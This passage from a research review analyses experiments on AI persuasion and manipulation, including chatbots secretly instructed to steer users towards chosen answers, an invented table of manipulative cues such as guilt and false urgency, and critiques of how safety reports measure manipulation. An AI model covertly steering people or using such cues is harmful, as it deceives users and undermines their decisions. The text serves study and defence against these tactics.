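A large number of claims could persuade people in several ways. Each claim might add a little evidence, or a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular person. Either would be a reasonable basis for changing one's mind. But people may also take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing any of them. Hackenburg and colleagues say their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

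A third difficulty is that people may be less critical when they think they are talking to an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. An AI argued against every participant's view, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking with another person. Those who believed they were talking with an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, many people described an AI's position as fixed, which gave them little reason to try to change it.

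In these studies the same kind of AI argued under both labels, so better reasons cannot explain the extra persuasion, but that doesn't make it illegitimate. People who argue back are often defending their position rather than weighing the other one, and Tomaino describes those who argued less as more open to the opposing view. They may have listened more fairly, or they may have let weak arguments through. The finding also conflicts with Ballot and colleagues' result that a chatbot was less persuasive about COVID-19 when people knew it was an AI. Perhaps people care more about who is speaking in disputes over facts than in disputes over the best time to exercise.

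People may argue back less against a partner that seems less human, which also complicates the comparison with debaters. Slowing the AI down cut the number of claims and gave people more time to think, but it also made the AI seem more human, by 7.5 points out of 100. The slower AI may therefore have lost some of its effect because people argued back more. As a result, the experiment cannot show whether the AI's advantage came from more good reasons, from overload or from listeners who didn't bother to object.

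Overload should have made the AI's effect fade faster than the human persuaders' effect, but it didn't, which is weak evidence against overload. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points (14% remained) and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4 (5% remained). The comparison is rough because the humans' remaining effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

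### Separating good reasons from overload

An experiment could separate the effect of good reasons from the effect of overload by independently varying the strength of the claims and the time people have to consider them. Researchers would first collect true claims for a policy and ask experts with different political views to rate how much each one should count. One AI would use only the five strongest claims, and a second would add thirty weak ones. Half of each AI's listeners would talk with it at its usual pace, while the other half would receive one claim at a time, with a pause and a tool for checking it.

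The two explanations predict different effects (the numbers are invented):

| Claims | Good reasons: usual pace | Good reasons: time to check | Overload: usual pace | Overload: time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five strong | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Five strong, thirty weak | 10 | 10 | 14 | 10 |

If people respond to the strength of the reasons, the thirty weak claims should add little at either pace. If overload is responsible, the weak claims should add several points at the usual pace, and most of that gain should disappear when people have time to check. If the gain remains even with plenty of time, that would suggest that people count arguments instead of weighing them.

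The checking tool should confirm or correct the AI's claims without adding new evidence. Otherwise, a smaller effect might mean only that people had learned what the AI left out. Omissions need a separate test because, as Argyle notes in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, the ideal of letting the better argument win works only if people can consider reliable information about many positions. The researchers could show some listeners the five strongest opposing claims afterwards. They could also tell half of the listeners that a person was writing the messages. If the weak claims worked better on people who thought they were talking with an AI, that would mean people were accepting bad arguments because they argued back less.

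## Studies that count manipulative tactics as well as belief change

To learn whether manipulation and large belief shifts go together, researchers have to measure both in the same conversations. Akbulut and colleagues did this at Google DeepMind in nine experiments with 10,101 people. They tested Gemini 3 Pro on public policy, finance and health in each of three countries (the UK, the US and India).

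### How the experiments worked

The finance participants thought they were trying out an AI investment platform. They read about two fictional funds, one steady and one risky, and divided an imaginary sum, such as $1,000, between them. The health participants chose between two fictional supplements, for example a sleeping tablet that works fast but leaves some people groggy and a slower one with few side effects. The policy participants rated a proposal, such as ending tax breaks for private schools, from 0 to 100.

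A computer then randomly assigned about a third of the participants to each of these groups:

- The card group turned over cards that favoured one side.
- The hidden-goal group discussed the choice with Gemini, which had secret instructions to promote one side. The researchers told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.
- The cue group also talked with a Gemini that had a secret goal, but its instructions told it to use specific manipulative cues.

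Everyone then answered the original question again. The researchers counted a belief as strengthened if the person moved at least halfway from their starting point to the end of the scale they already favoured, for instance from 60 to 80. They counted it as flipped if the person crossed the midpoint to the side that the AI or the cards supported. A two-point move from 51 to 49 could therefore count as a success for the AI even though a 35-point move from 90 to 55 could not.

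The researchers also measured behaviour. Policy participants could sign a petition or donate part of a bonus to a campaign group. Finance participants could invest a bonus or ask to see a professional adviser, and health participants had similar choices. Asking for an adviser counted as a success for the AI, although a sceptical investor might also ask for one.

Neither AI is a clear example of honest persuasion. People in both groups thought the AI was helping them make a decision, but it was steering them towards an answer the researchers had chosen. An AI probably can't hide that from people without deceiving them. On accounts that treat hidden influence as manipulation, both AIs were manipulating people whether or not they used any manipulative cues.

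The cards were also slanted. In the policy experiments, the researchers presented them as summaries of opinions from top Google results, but each participant saw only one side, sometimes under headings such as "Wrecking the informal sector". The experiments therefore compare more manipulation with less and cannot show what an open and balanced adviser would have achieved.

### Counting the cues

The researchers looked for eight manipulative cues from El-Sayed and colleagues' longer list. They chose these eight after consulting experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics. The examples below are invented.

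| Cue | Example from an AI promoting a tram line |
|---|---|
| Appeal to guilt | "If you vote no, you're leaving your elderly neighbours stranded." |
| Appeal to fear | "Without a tram, this town will be dead in five years." |
| Othering and maligning | "The only people against this are selfish drivers." |
| Doubt in one's environment | "You can't believe anything the local paper prints." |
| Doubt in one's perception | "You only think the buses are fine because you've stopped noticing." |
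| False promise | "Your house will double in value." |
| Social conformity pressure | "Everyone on your street has already signed." |
| False urgency or scarcity | "If you don't decide today, the chance is gone for good." |

None of the eight cues covers false statements of fact in general. An AI that invented a figure for passenger numbers would show none of them, unless the figure also served to frighten people or promise them something. This is a serious gap, because invented evidence worked well in the conspiracy experiments.

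The list may also include some fair arguments. For example, "doubt in one's environment" includes questioning information from the news media, which is sometimes justified. The researchers also simulated conversations in which an AI simply helped an artificial user reach a decision. Only 1.9% of its responses contained a cue, but doubt in one's environment was more prominent in these conversations than in those with a persuasive AI. Some of that doubt may have been ordinary critical thinking.

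A language model judged whether each response contained the cues. It was right about 95% of the time on clear examples labelled by university professors. On harder cases, drawn from responses that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it agreed with human raters only 57% of the time, and the raters rejected about 30% of its flags.

The human raters were also an unreliable standard. In a small exercise, the researchers compared experts' labels for some of the hard cases with labels from the AI judge and from laypeople. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.15 between the experts and the judge, and −0.046 between the experts and laypeople. Akbulut and colleagues find the closer agreement with the judge encouraging, but 0.15 is still very low. People seem to disagree about what counts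 as a guilt trip or an exaggerated danger when the case is not obvious.

The judge's mistakes matter less for comparing the two AIs than for estimating how often each one used cues. If the judge made the same kinds of mistakes with both, those mistakes could make a difference between the AIs harder to detect but could not create one.

### Three times the cues, similar outcomes

The judge rated only the policy conversations, because the researchers had validated it only on that subject. It found a cue in 8.8% of responses from the AI with just a hidden goal and in 30.3% of responses from the AI with instructions to use cues. The effects on participants were much closer together:

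| Public policy | Cards | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with a manipulative cue | not rated | 8.8% | 30.3% |
| Strengthened their belief | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Flipped their belief | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Signed a petition for the AI's side | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Donated to the AI's side | 12% | 15% | 15% |

None of the four differences between the two AIs was statistically significant. If a policy conversation is equally likely to have come from either AI, learning that the participant flipped raises the probability that the AI had instructions to use cues from 50% to only about 52%.

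Participants hardly noticed the difference in tactics. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the AI with a hidden goal at 3.70 for giving a balanced view and the one with cues at 3.50. They found the two equally helpful and equally enjoyable to talk to.

The two percentages overstate the difference in tactics between the groups, because they describe single responses and each conversation had at least five. If cues were spread randomly across responses, about 84% of five-response conversations in the cue group would contain at least one, compared with about 37% in the hidden-goal group. Cues probably cluster in certain conversations, so the true figures may be lower. Many people in the hidden-goal group therefore encountered some manipulation too.

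The experiments also cannot rule out a modest persuasive benefit from manipulation. Tripling the rate of cues made no large difference to policy views, but the share of participants who flipped was about 3 or 4 percentage points higher in the cue group, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 3 points lower to 10 points higher.

### Where manipulative instructions did help

Instructions to use cues had clearer effects on beliefs about finance and health:

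| Belief outcome | Cards | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance: strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health: strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The two AIs differed significantly in three of these four rows, all except flipped beliefs in finance. The largest gap was in health. There, if the probability that the AI had instructions to use cues started at 50%, learning that someone's belief flipped would raise it to about 58%. Behaviour did not differ significantly between the two AIs in either subject.

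The cue group had the higher figure in all twelve comparisons between the AIs across the three subjects, though sometimes by less than a percentage point. The comparisons are not independent, because each person contributed to several of them, but the pattern suggests that manipulative instructions gave the AI a small advantage. The paper's conclusion that tactics and effects do not reliably move together is right, but it would be wrong to conclude that they are unrelated.

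The cues themselves may not have caused the advantage. In the health experiments, participants rated the AI instructed to use cues as more knowledgeable (3.32 out of 5, compared with 2.78) and more helpful (3.16, compared with 2.71). The researchers suspect that Gemini's safeguards on health made it stick closely to the information in its instructions, which made its conversations dull. Instructions to use cues might have made it stick less closely to that information, so that it gave people more to think about as well as more pressure. Nobody counted cues in the health or finance conversations, so we do not know how much more manipulative the AI became in them.

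The AI with only a hidden goal was significantly worse than the health cards at strengthening people's views about supplements. One possible reason is that the cards were written as enthusiastic or disappointed user reviews, which people may have found more convincing than a repetitive chatbot.

How effective the AI appears depends heavily on the cards it is compared with. In the cue group, 59% of health participants strengthened their belief, compared with 49% of finance participants. But Akbulut and colleagues report an odds ratio for each AI relative to the cards, which was 1.04 in health and 4.76 in finance. The AI looks far more powerful in finance mainly because the finance cards had so little effect. A developer could therefore lower a model's odds ratio by writing more persuasive cards, without changing the model.

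The cards also differed from the AI in more than their arguments. People who read cards could not ask questions and did not spend five rounds thinking about the choice. The researchers suggest that conversation may have helped people understand the technical details of the funds. An AI with no goal, like the one in the simulated conversations, would have been a better comparison, because it would show how much people change their minds just from talking a decision through.

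The measure's name adds to the confusion. The researchers deliberately chose the term "persuasive efficacy", but they call the same thing "manipulative efficacy" in the section that defines their measures and in the heading of the main results chart. In finance, the AI told not to deceive anyone raised the share of people who strengthened their belief from 17% to 42%, and the AI told to use manipulative cues raised it to 49%. About three-quarters of the AI's "manipulative efficacy" on that measure therefore appeared without any instruction to use such cues.

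### Which cues went with belief change

Participants who encountered appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change their beliefs or behaviour, while those who encountered attempts to malign other people or instil doubt were more likely to.

The researchers did not randomly assign cues within a conversation. The AI chose when to use them, and may have done so partly in response to how the conversation was going. The results therefore don't establish that guilt trips backfire or that attacks on other people work. Both are plausible, and the first would fit with the fact that people often resent being made to feel guilty.

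Suppose that guilt trips have no effect whatsoever, and that an AI talks with 100 stubborn people and 100 open-minded ones. Of the stubborn people, 20% will flip whatever the AI does, and of the open-minded ones, 60% will. The AI tries guilt on 40 of the stubborn people, because nothing else is working, and on only 10 of the open-minded ones. The results (invented, like the rest of the example) would look like this:

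| | People | Flipped | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI used guilt | 50 | 14 | 28% |
| AI did not use guilt | 150 | 66 | 44% |

Guilt seems to put people off, although it had no effect. The same problem can make a useless cue look effective. For example, a participant who complains about greedy landlords may prompt the AI to criticise them too, but that participant was probably going to support rent controls anyway.

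If some of what the judge coded as instilling doubt was fair criticism of a source, a link between doubt and belief change may partly show that people respond to good reasons.

The correlations are still a reason not to expect a manipulation score made by adding up cues to predict belief change. The three most common cues were fear, guilt and maligning others, so a model could raise its score a great deal by using fear and guilt, which went with less belief change.

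### Odds ratios in safety reports

Google DeepMind says it bases its tests of its models for harmful manipulation on these evaluations. Other companies also test for it. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), for example, includes harmful manipulation in the same assessment as weapons and cyberattacks.

The Gemini 3 Pro safety report, published four months before the full study, included a smaller version of it, run in the UK. Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, both when the models were told to persuade and when they were only meant to help a simulated user decide. But the two models did not differ significantly in how much they changed people's beliefs and behaviour. The sample was small, so this is weaker evidence for the same conclusion than the later study provides.

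Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), the shorter document that accompanied the model's release, does not mention that the new model used manipulative tactics more often. Its entry on harmful manipulation reports only that the model's "manipulative efficacy" beat the baseline, showed no significant gain over earlier models and did not reach the alert threshold.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that the highest odds ratio for belief change was 3.6, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro and below the alert threshold, but it again leaves out the cues. The blogger thezvi complained in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that the card only summarises these safety tests. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's list of full safety reports still included only Gemini 3 Pro.

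An odds ratio of 3.6 is hard to interpret. It could mean that the share of people who changed their belief rose from 17% to 42%, or from 50% to 78%. It is also the highest of several results, so the typical effect was smaller. Neither the card nor the earlier safety report gives the odds ratio that would trigger an alert.

The figure does not show that the model manipulated anyone, because the AI that was told not to deceive people reached almost the same odds ratio for strengthened beliefs, 3.53, in the finance experiments. A future model could use twice as many guilt trips as Gemini 3 Pro and stay below the alert threshold, because the guilt trips don't change anyone's mind.

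The result may also not carry over to other countries. In the full study, people in India strengthened their beliefs about health and public policy less often than people in the UK and the US, but were more likely to act on them, for example by donating. A threshold based on British participants' beliefs could miss an effect on Indian participants' behaviour.

An efficacy score also doesn't measure whether a model will agree to manipulate people. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would try to persuade someone on topics such as radicalisation, but not whether the attempts worked. OpenAI's and Anthropic's recent models almost always refused on the most extreme topics. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request, without the researchers having to trick it. The researchers concluded that Gemini had become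 worse in this respect, while its safety documents reported no significant change in efficacy.

Google DeepMind could take tactics into account without rewriting its rules, because the current version of its framework allows it to base alert thresholds on expert assessments and other information as well as test results. It already counts manipulative cues, so it could at least publish the counts next to the odds ratio.

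## Experiments with hidden aims: what concealment and disclosure do to the effect

Both persuasive AIs in Google DeepMind's experiments hid their goals, so comparing them cannot show how hiding those goals affected people. To measure that, researchers have to vary whether people know the AI's goal. They can have the AI hide its goal from some people and disclose it to others, or tell some people partway through a conversation what the AI is doing.

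If manipulation is essentially hidden influence, and large shifts in belief come from manipulation, then a persuader who hides their aim should change people's beliefs more than one who discloses it.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) compared hidden and open persuasion over two months of chatbot use. Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified version of the chatbot. The third also used the unmodified version, then had one conversation with an AI that openly tried to persuade them.

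| Persuasion | Effect on attitudes | Equivalent change on a yes-or-no policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 percentage points |

The single open conversation had more than ten times the effect of eight weeks of covert argument. These figures imply that if 100 people went through each kind of persuasion, the open persuader would bring about 21 extra people to the AI's side and the covert one about 1. Someone who assumed that the larger effect came from hidden influence would therefore have picked the wrong chatbot.

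The groups also differed in their exposure to arguments, so this doesn't show that concealment makes persuasion weaker. Everyone in the open group had a conversation about the policy, while people in the covert group encountered an argument only if the topic came up. If one in ten of them discussed it, and the chatbot moved each of those people by 0.34 standard deviations, the average effect across the group would be 0.034, exactly what Kalla found. Covert argument would then have been about as persuasive as open argument for the people who encountered it.

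Timing may have widened the gap too. The effect of an argument made in the second week had six weeks to fade, whereas the open conversation came at the end. People in the open group could also tell which answer the AI was promoting. A cleaner test would give everyone one conversation of the same length about the policy and hide the AI's aim from half of them.

Even with these problems, the experiment is a counterexample to the idea that manipulative influence must be strong. On the hidden-influence view, the covert chatbot was trying to manipulate people for eight weeks, but it had almost no effect.

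### Experiments and ordinary use

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger chatbots pose to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. Researchers pay participants to discuss a policy for about ten minutes, but someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe has not agreed to that and can leave if it starts arguing for a policy.

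Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the persuasive power AI shows in experiments has not carried over to the real world at all. Political campaigns and intelligence agencies can use the same technology, so we should expect to see its effects by now, but Tadepalli finds no evidence of them. Simon also thinks real-world influence may be harder to achieve.

The lack of visible cases is only weak evidence about covert persuasion. A shift of one percentage point is enough to decide a close vote, but nobody could spot it in an election result, and whoever caused it would have good reason to keep quiet. Kalla's experiment is better evidence because Kalla knew who had the covert chatbot and who did not. But that chatbot tried to persuade people only when the conversation gave it an opening, and a company that wanted to sway its users could make a chatbot raise the subject.

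The gap between experiments and ordinary use is another reason not to treat effect size as a property of the AI alone. The same model, arguing no more or less honestly, might have a large effect on someone paid to listen and almost none on someone making dinner.

### Harmful and helpful hidden aims

The main opposing evidence comes from *The Hidden Puppet Master*, which reports that harmful hidden aims shifted beliefs significantly more than helpful ones. In the study, 1,035 people in the US and the UK each chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. Before and after the conversation, they rated a related statement, such as "Overworking can improve life outcomes", from 0 to 100.

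Participants talked with one of three kinds of AI. The first had a harmful hidden aim, such as getting them to spend more or to rely on it emotionally. The second had a helpful hidden aim, such as encouraging rest or cheaper options. The third was neutral and had instructions to present pros and cons and let participants decide. Half of each kind also received personal information about the participant.

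| AI | Shift without personal information | Shift with personal information |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful hidden aim | +9.7 | +10.4 |
| Helpful hidden aim | −2.8 | −0.4 |
| Neutral | +3.5 | −0.5 |

Personal information made no significant difference, as in the political experiments.

The paper describes the shifts as movement towards each AI's aim, which would mean that the helpful AI slightly backfired, but the signs may be mixed up. The paper gives an average of 5.8 points for the four groups with hidden aims, but their shifts in the table average 4.2 unless the two negative figures are counted as positive. Counting them that way would make sense if the table shows plain changes in rating, because the helpful AI was generally meant to make people agree less with statements like the one about overworking. On that reading, the helpful AI moved people about 3 points in the intended direction,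 relative to the neutral AI, and the harmful AI moved them 8.6 points, which is still the larger effect.

The paper's explanation is that the harmful AI had more room to move people's ratings. If someone rates the statement about overworking at 20, a harmful AI can raise the rating by up to 80 points, while a helpful one can lower it by only 20. The size of this advantage depends on the starting rating. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) later used eight statements from the same study, and its participants started at about 37 on average. If people in the original study had also started there and moved in proportion to the available room, an upward shift of 8.6 points would correspond to a downward shift of about 5. That would account for much of the gap, but 37 probably exaggerates the difference in room, because the later participants discussed topics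 on which they had given low ratings.

The helpful aims were also vaguer. One harmful AI steered people towards a particular worldview, while its helpful counterpart presented several perspectives and encouraged people to be humble about what they know. An AI that offers several perspectives has little reason to move people far in any direction.

More importantly, the study does not compare manipulation with honest persuasion. The harmful and helpful AIs had the same instructions except for the aim. Both had to steer the user secretly and could choose from the same list of tactics, which included guilt, flattery and false scarcity. On the hidden-influence view, both were manipulating people, yet one produced a shift of about 10 points and the other close to zero. The size of the shift depended on what the AI was arguing for.

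The difference between the harmful AI and the neutral one remains despite these objections. If the shifts followed a bell curve, which they did only roughly, about 32% of people who talked with the harmful AI would have moved 20 points or more towards the harmful aim, compared with 20% of those who talked with the neutral one. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.6. If the two AIs are equally likely at first, a shift that large raises the probability of a harmful hidden aim from 50% to about 62%.

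That is modest evidence, and it comes from comparing a persuader with an adviser that was not trying to persuade anyone. An AI that openly argued for overwork, using accurate evidence, might have beaten the neutral AI by just as much, but the study did not include one.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* also cites an experiment by Sahand Sabour and colleagues in which an AI with only a covert incentive was nearly as effective as one that also used explicit psychological strategies. This fits Google DeepMind's finding that telling an AI to use manipulative cues added little to the effect of a hidden goal.

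The harmful AI's 10-point shift also helps to explain Kalla's result. A covert AI can evidently move people in a single conversation when they have asked for advice on the topic it targets. The tiny effect of Kalla's covert chatbot may therefore be due more to how rarely it had a chance to argue than to its secrecy.

### Flagging manipulation as it happens

Smith and colleagues tested what happens when people find out about the manipulation during the conversation. They adapted the AI with a harmful hidden aim, ran it on a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and had 488 Americans ask it for advice, each sending seven to ten messages. They added an interface called DISARM for 238 participants chosen at random.

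After the AI's third reply, these participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, followed by a short tutorial. From then on, each manipulative reply had a tag below it that labelled the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Participants could click on a reply to highlight the relevant phrase, see the name of the tactic and read about the hidden aim it might serve. A summary gave the number of manipulative replies and described what a healthier assistant would have done.

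People moved 15.3 points towards the AI's aim without the flags and 3.3 points with them, which is 78% less. The standardised difference between the groups was 0.50.

The flags may have reduced the AI's effect by more than 78%. Participants discussed statements they had rated low, so their ratings would probably have risen somewhat even without the AI. If this drift added 3 points in both groups, the flags cut the AI's real effect from about 12 points to almost nothing. The difference between the groups is 12 points with or without the drift.

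Few people confronted the AI about its motives, even when the interface had pointed them out. In those conversations, fewer than 5% of messages did so, while 28% argued with the content of what the AI had written and about 40% showed no resistance. People who resisted less tended to move further towards the AI's aim. But the researchers did not assign anyone a way of responding, so the link may only reflect that people who already agree have less reason to argue.

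The flags also lowered people's opinion of the AI. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants with flags rated it 3.5 for good intentions, compared with 5.0 among those without. The group with flags also rated its advice as more biased, less accurate and less helpful. This AI deserved their distrust because it was trying to talk them into things like risky investments. But the experiment cannot show whether people discounted all of its advice or only the manipulative parts.

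Several other features of the interface could have contributed. Learning that an adviser has a hidden aim is a good reason to trust the advice less, whatever tactics the adviser uses. The description of a healthier assistant may have given people counterarguments. And a notice that a chatbot is manipulative makes it fairly clear that the researchers hope to see some resistance.

DISARM could not yet do the same for an ordinary chatbot. The experimental AI had to choose its tactic and aim before writing each reply, and the interface displayed those choices. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, two of them agreed only moderately on a sample of 100 replies, and a language model's labels hardly matched theirs.

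### A warning before the conversation

A much simpler intervention also has a large effect. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed some participants a short warning before they talked with an AI. It explained that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present information selectively.

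In the first of two experiments, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of fifteen political questions with Grok 4.5. The AI usually argued against the participant's initial view. Participants who saw no warning moved about 8 points toward the AI's position on average, and the warnings cut this movement by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%).

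Some participants in the second experiment also learned which side the AI would argue for. This made no detectable difference, so a general reminder that an AI may be biased seems to have been about as useful as knowing this particular AI's aim.

Orchinik and Rand point out that there are usually reasonably compelling arguments on both sides of such political questions. People who resisted the AI after reading the warning may therefore have resisted some good arguments along with the bad ones, so the result doesn't show that 48% of the AI's influence was manipulation.

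In the first experiment, researchers told the AI to use facts with some participants and emotional appeals with others. If the warning mainly helped people see through manipulation, we might expect it to weaken the emotional appeals more. But its effect did not vary detectably across strategies or topics. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, since the experiments could have missed a moderate difference and a list of facts can also mislead.

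The warning did not significantly lower people's trust in generative AI as a whole. That makes it less likely that they came to distrust every chatbot, but they may still have given too little weight to everything in this one conversation. Orchinik and Rand leave to future research whether the warning also weakens persuasion that benefits people.

### The disclosure test

These experiments suggest a test for manipulation that does not rely on the size of the original effect. Researchers measure how much an AI influences people, then tell another group what the AI is doing and measure how much of the effect remains.

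If an influence disappears when people understand it, it probably depended on their not understanding it. A furniture salesman's claim that a sofa is the last one stops working once customers know about the other forty. A heart surgeon who wants a patient to agree to an operation can say so openly, and the scan is no less convincing. In an ordinary persuasion experiment, a 12-point shift that would vanish on disclosure looks the same as one that would survive it.

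At first sight, the results so far fit the idea:

| Experiment | Persuader | What people learned | Reduction in the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | AI with a harmful hidden aim | Its tactics and aim | 78% |
| Orchinik and Rand | AI arguing a political case | That AIs can persuade, manipulate and mislead | 48% |
| *Just the facts* | AI debunking a conspiracy theory | That it would try to persuade them | About 16%, possibly zero |

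Of the AIs in the table, the debunking AI in *Just the facts* comes closest to an honest persuader. It still lowered belief by 9.1 points when people knew it would try to persuade them, and the data favour no difference from the standard conversation by about 6.5 to 1. But the estimate is imprecise. The 95% credible interval, the range that probably contains the true difference, runs from an effect 6.1 points weaker to one 2.5 points stronger. The standard effect was about 11 points, so the disclosure could have cut it by half, as the warning did in the political experiments.

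The three disclosures also differed greatly in harshness. People told that an AI will try to persuade them may expect good arguments, but people told that it is manipulative have reason to expect bad ones. The results in the table may therefore reflect how harsh the warnings were as much as how honest the AIs were.

An AI can also pass the test while manipulating people. The father who guilt-trips his daughter into staying away from New York manipulates her without hiding anything. Invented evidence can also still persuade people after the AI discloses its aim, because you can know that an AI wants to persuade you without knowing which of its statistics are false. Exposing a lie requires identifying the false claim, which is a correction rather than a disclosure of the AI's aim.

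### Flagging an honest persuader

A bigger problem is that honest persuasion can fail the test. Suppose a hospital's app warns patients, next to a surgeon's explanation, that the surgeon may be trying to manipulate them. Some would refuse an operation they need, so the surgeon's influence would shrink even though nothing was wrong with the explanation.

To interpret a drop in the effect, researchers therefore need to flag an honest persuader in the same way as a manipulative one. Imagine an experiment with two AIs that are equally persuasive when nobody flags them (the numbers are invented):

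| AI | Shift without flags | Shift with flags, if flags expose manipulation | Shift with flags, if flags cause general distrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 15 | 3 | 3 |
| Honest | 15 | 13 | 3 |

The manipulative AI loses 12 points under both explanations, so telling them apart requires a comparison with the honest AI. If the honest AI loses only 2 points, the other 10 points of the manipulative AI's loss plausibly come from exposing its methods. If the honest AI also loses 12, the flags weaken honest arguments just as much, and the drop is no evidence of manipulation.

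Flagging the two AIs "in the same way" could mean two things. Researchers could put the same accusing tags, falsely, on the honest AI's replies to measure how much damage the labels do by themselves. Or they could describe each AI's methods accurately and in neutral language, for example "This reply uses a study to change your view" and "This reply uses guilt to change your view". The second approach is closer to testing the main question, whether the influence persists when people know how it works. It would be best to do both, because even a neutral description of a guilt trip sounds worse than a neutral description of a study.

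The AIs would also need to argue for the same conclusions to people with similar starting beliefs. Otherwise one AI might change beliefs more because its audience started further from its conclusion.

Designers of protective tools need this comparison too. An interface that makes people ignore a chatbot's bad investment advice is useful, but it could do more harm than the manipulation it prevents if it also makes them ignore accurate advice about chest pain.

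## Measurements that would let a persuasion result count for or against manipulation

The disclosure test compares people who know how an AI is influencing them with people who don't. Researchers can also compare people with an ideal listener, who responds only to relevant information. If a conversation persuades people much more often than it would persuade that listener, something besides the relevant information must have helped persuade them.

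Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) built such a listener for *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*. They were studying whether an AI plans its arguments by working out what someone else knows and wants, but their results are also relevant to manipulation.

### A rational bot and human listeners

In each game, a persuader tried to get a listener to choose one of three policy proposals, such as plans for regulating AI. Each proposal affected three things, for instance the safety of AI models, the speed of development and public trust, which made nine facts in all. The persuader knew all nine and the listener only five. The listener at first preferred, say, proposal C, while the persuader wanted A. Two of the four facts the listener lacked would win them over to A, but the other two would make B look best.

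The first listener was a "rational bot", a program that always chose the proposal that best fitted its assigned values, given the facts it had. It answered questions truthfully, believed every fact it was told and ignored all other appeals. An honest persuader could therefore win only by revealing some facts and holding back others. Revealing facts at random would have worked at most 7.5% of the time.

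OpenAI's o3, a 2025 reasoning model, won 65% of its games when it could see what the bot knew and valued, but only 6% when it had to find out by asking. Human persuaders won 22% of their games when they could see this information and 29% when they had to ask.

Moore and colleagues then replaced the bot with people. In one experiment, the listeners played a role with assigned values and could earn a bonus for choosing well by those values. In another, they used their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey. After each game, the researchers worked out what the bot would have chosen given the same information.

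| Listeners | Persuader | Persuaded the person | Would have persuaded the bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with assigned values | Human | 35% | 1% |
| People with assigned values | o3 | 58% | 9% |
| People with their own values | Human | 45% | 4% |
| People with their own values | o3 | 66% | 12% |

The facts that o3 revealed, weighed as the bot weighs them, explain only a small part of o3's success with people, and the same is true of the human persuaders. This gap is a reason to look for another cause, but it doesn't show whether that cause is manipulation.

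Much of the persuasion in these games probably wasn't manipulation. People with assigned values made the same choice as the bot in 61% of games, a different but equally good choice in 20%, and a better choice than the bot's in 19%. They almost never made a worse one. When two proposals looked equally good, the bot always stuck with its first choice, whereas a person might go along with the persuader because they would lose nothing by it.

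People also depart from the ideal before anyone tries to persuade them. Moore and colleagues dropped about half of the completed role-playing games because the listener's first choice, made before the persuader wrote anything, did not fit the assigned values and the available facts. Among people using their own values, the share was about 60%, perhaps because the estimates of those values were too crude. The survey let people say whether they wanted something to increase or decrease a little or a lot, but the researchers reduced each answer to liking it, disliking it or not minding.

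Values can also change for good reasons. In one conversation, o3 argued that tight safety controls often hide problems. Whether or not that argument was good, it could not have persuaded the bot, because the bot's values were fixed.

A persuader who moved people exactly as often as they moved the bot was not necessarily honest either. Beating the bot without lying always depended on withholding facts that would have led it to choose B, so the persuader could have been paltering, or misleading with true statements, in every game.

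### Checking the claims and the overall picture

To find out whether a belief shift came from manipulation, researchers need to measure how the AI produced it. They can start by having fact-checkers compare the AI's claims with independent sources, without telling them which AI made each claim or which side it supported. A second group of participants then has the same conversation with the false claims removed. If their beliefs shift less, deception produced part of the original shift.

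This measurement is useful for the trickery account of manipulation, though Noggle would also want to know whether the persuader meant to mislead. El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulative output without requiring that intent, so under their definition misrepresentation can count even if it was unintended.

An AI can mislead people with accurate claims, as the truth-constrained AI did when it promoted conspiracy theories. To detect this, experts could list the ten facts that matter most to a question before they see any conversation. Researchers would record which of the ten the AI mentioned, then quiz the listeners on all of them. If listeners know the facts that help the AI's side but are wrong about the rest, while people who read a balanced summary know both, the AI has probably misled the listeners by omission.

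Any short conversation leaves something out, though, and an open advocate has no duty to make the other side's case, so the fair comparison is with an honest advocate who has the same amount of time. Experts may also disagree about which facts matter, especially in politics.

### Whether beliefs follow the truth

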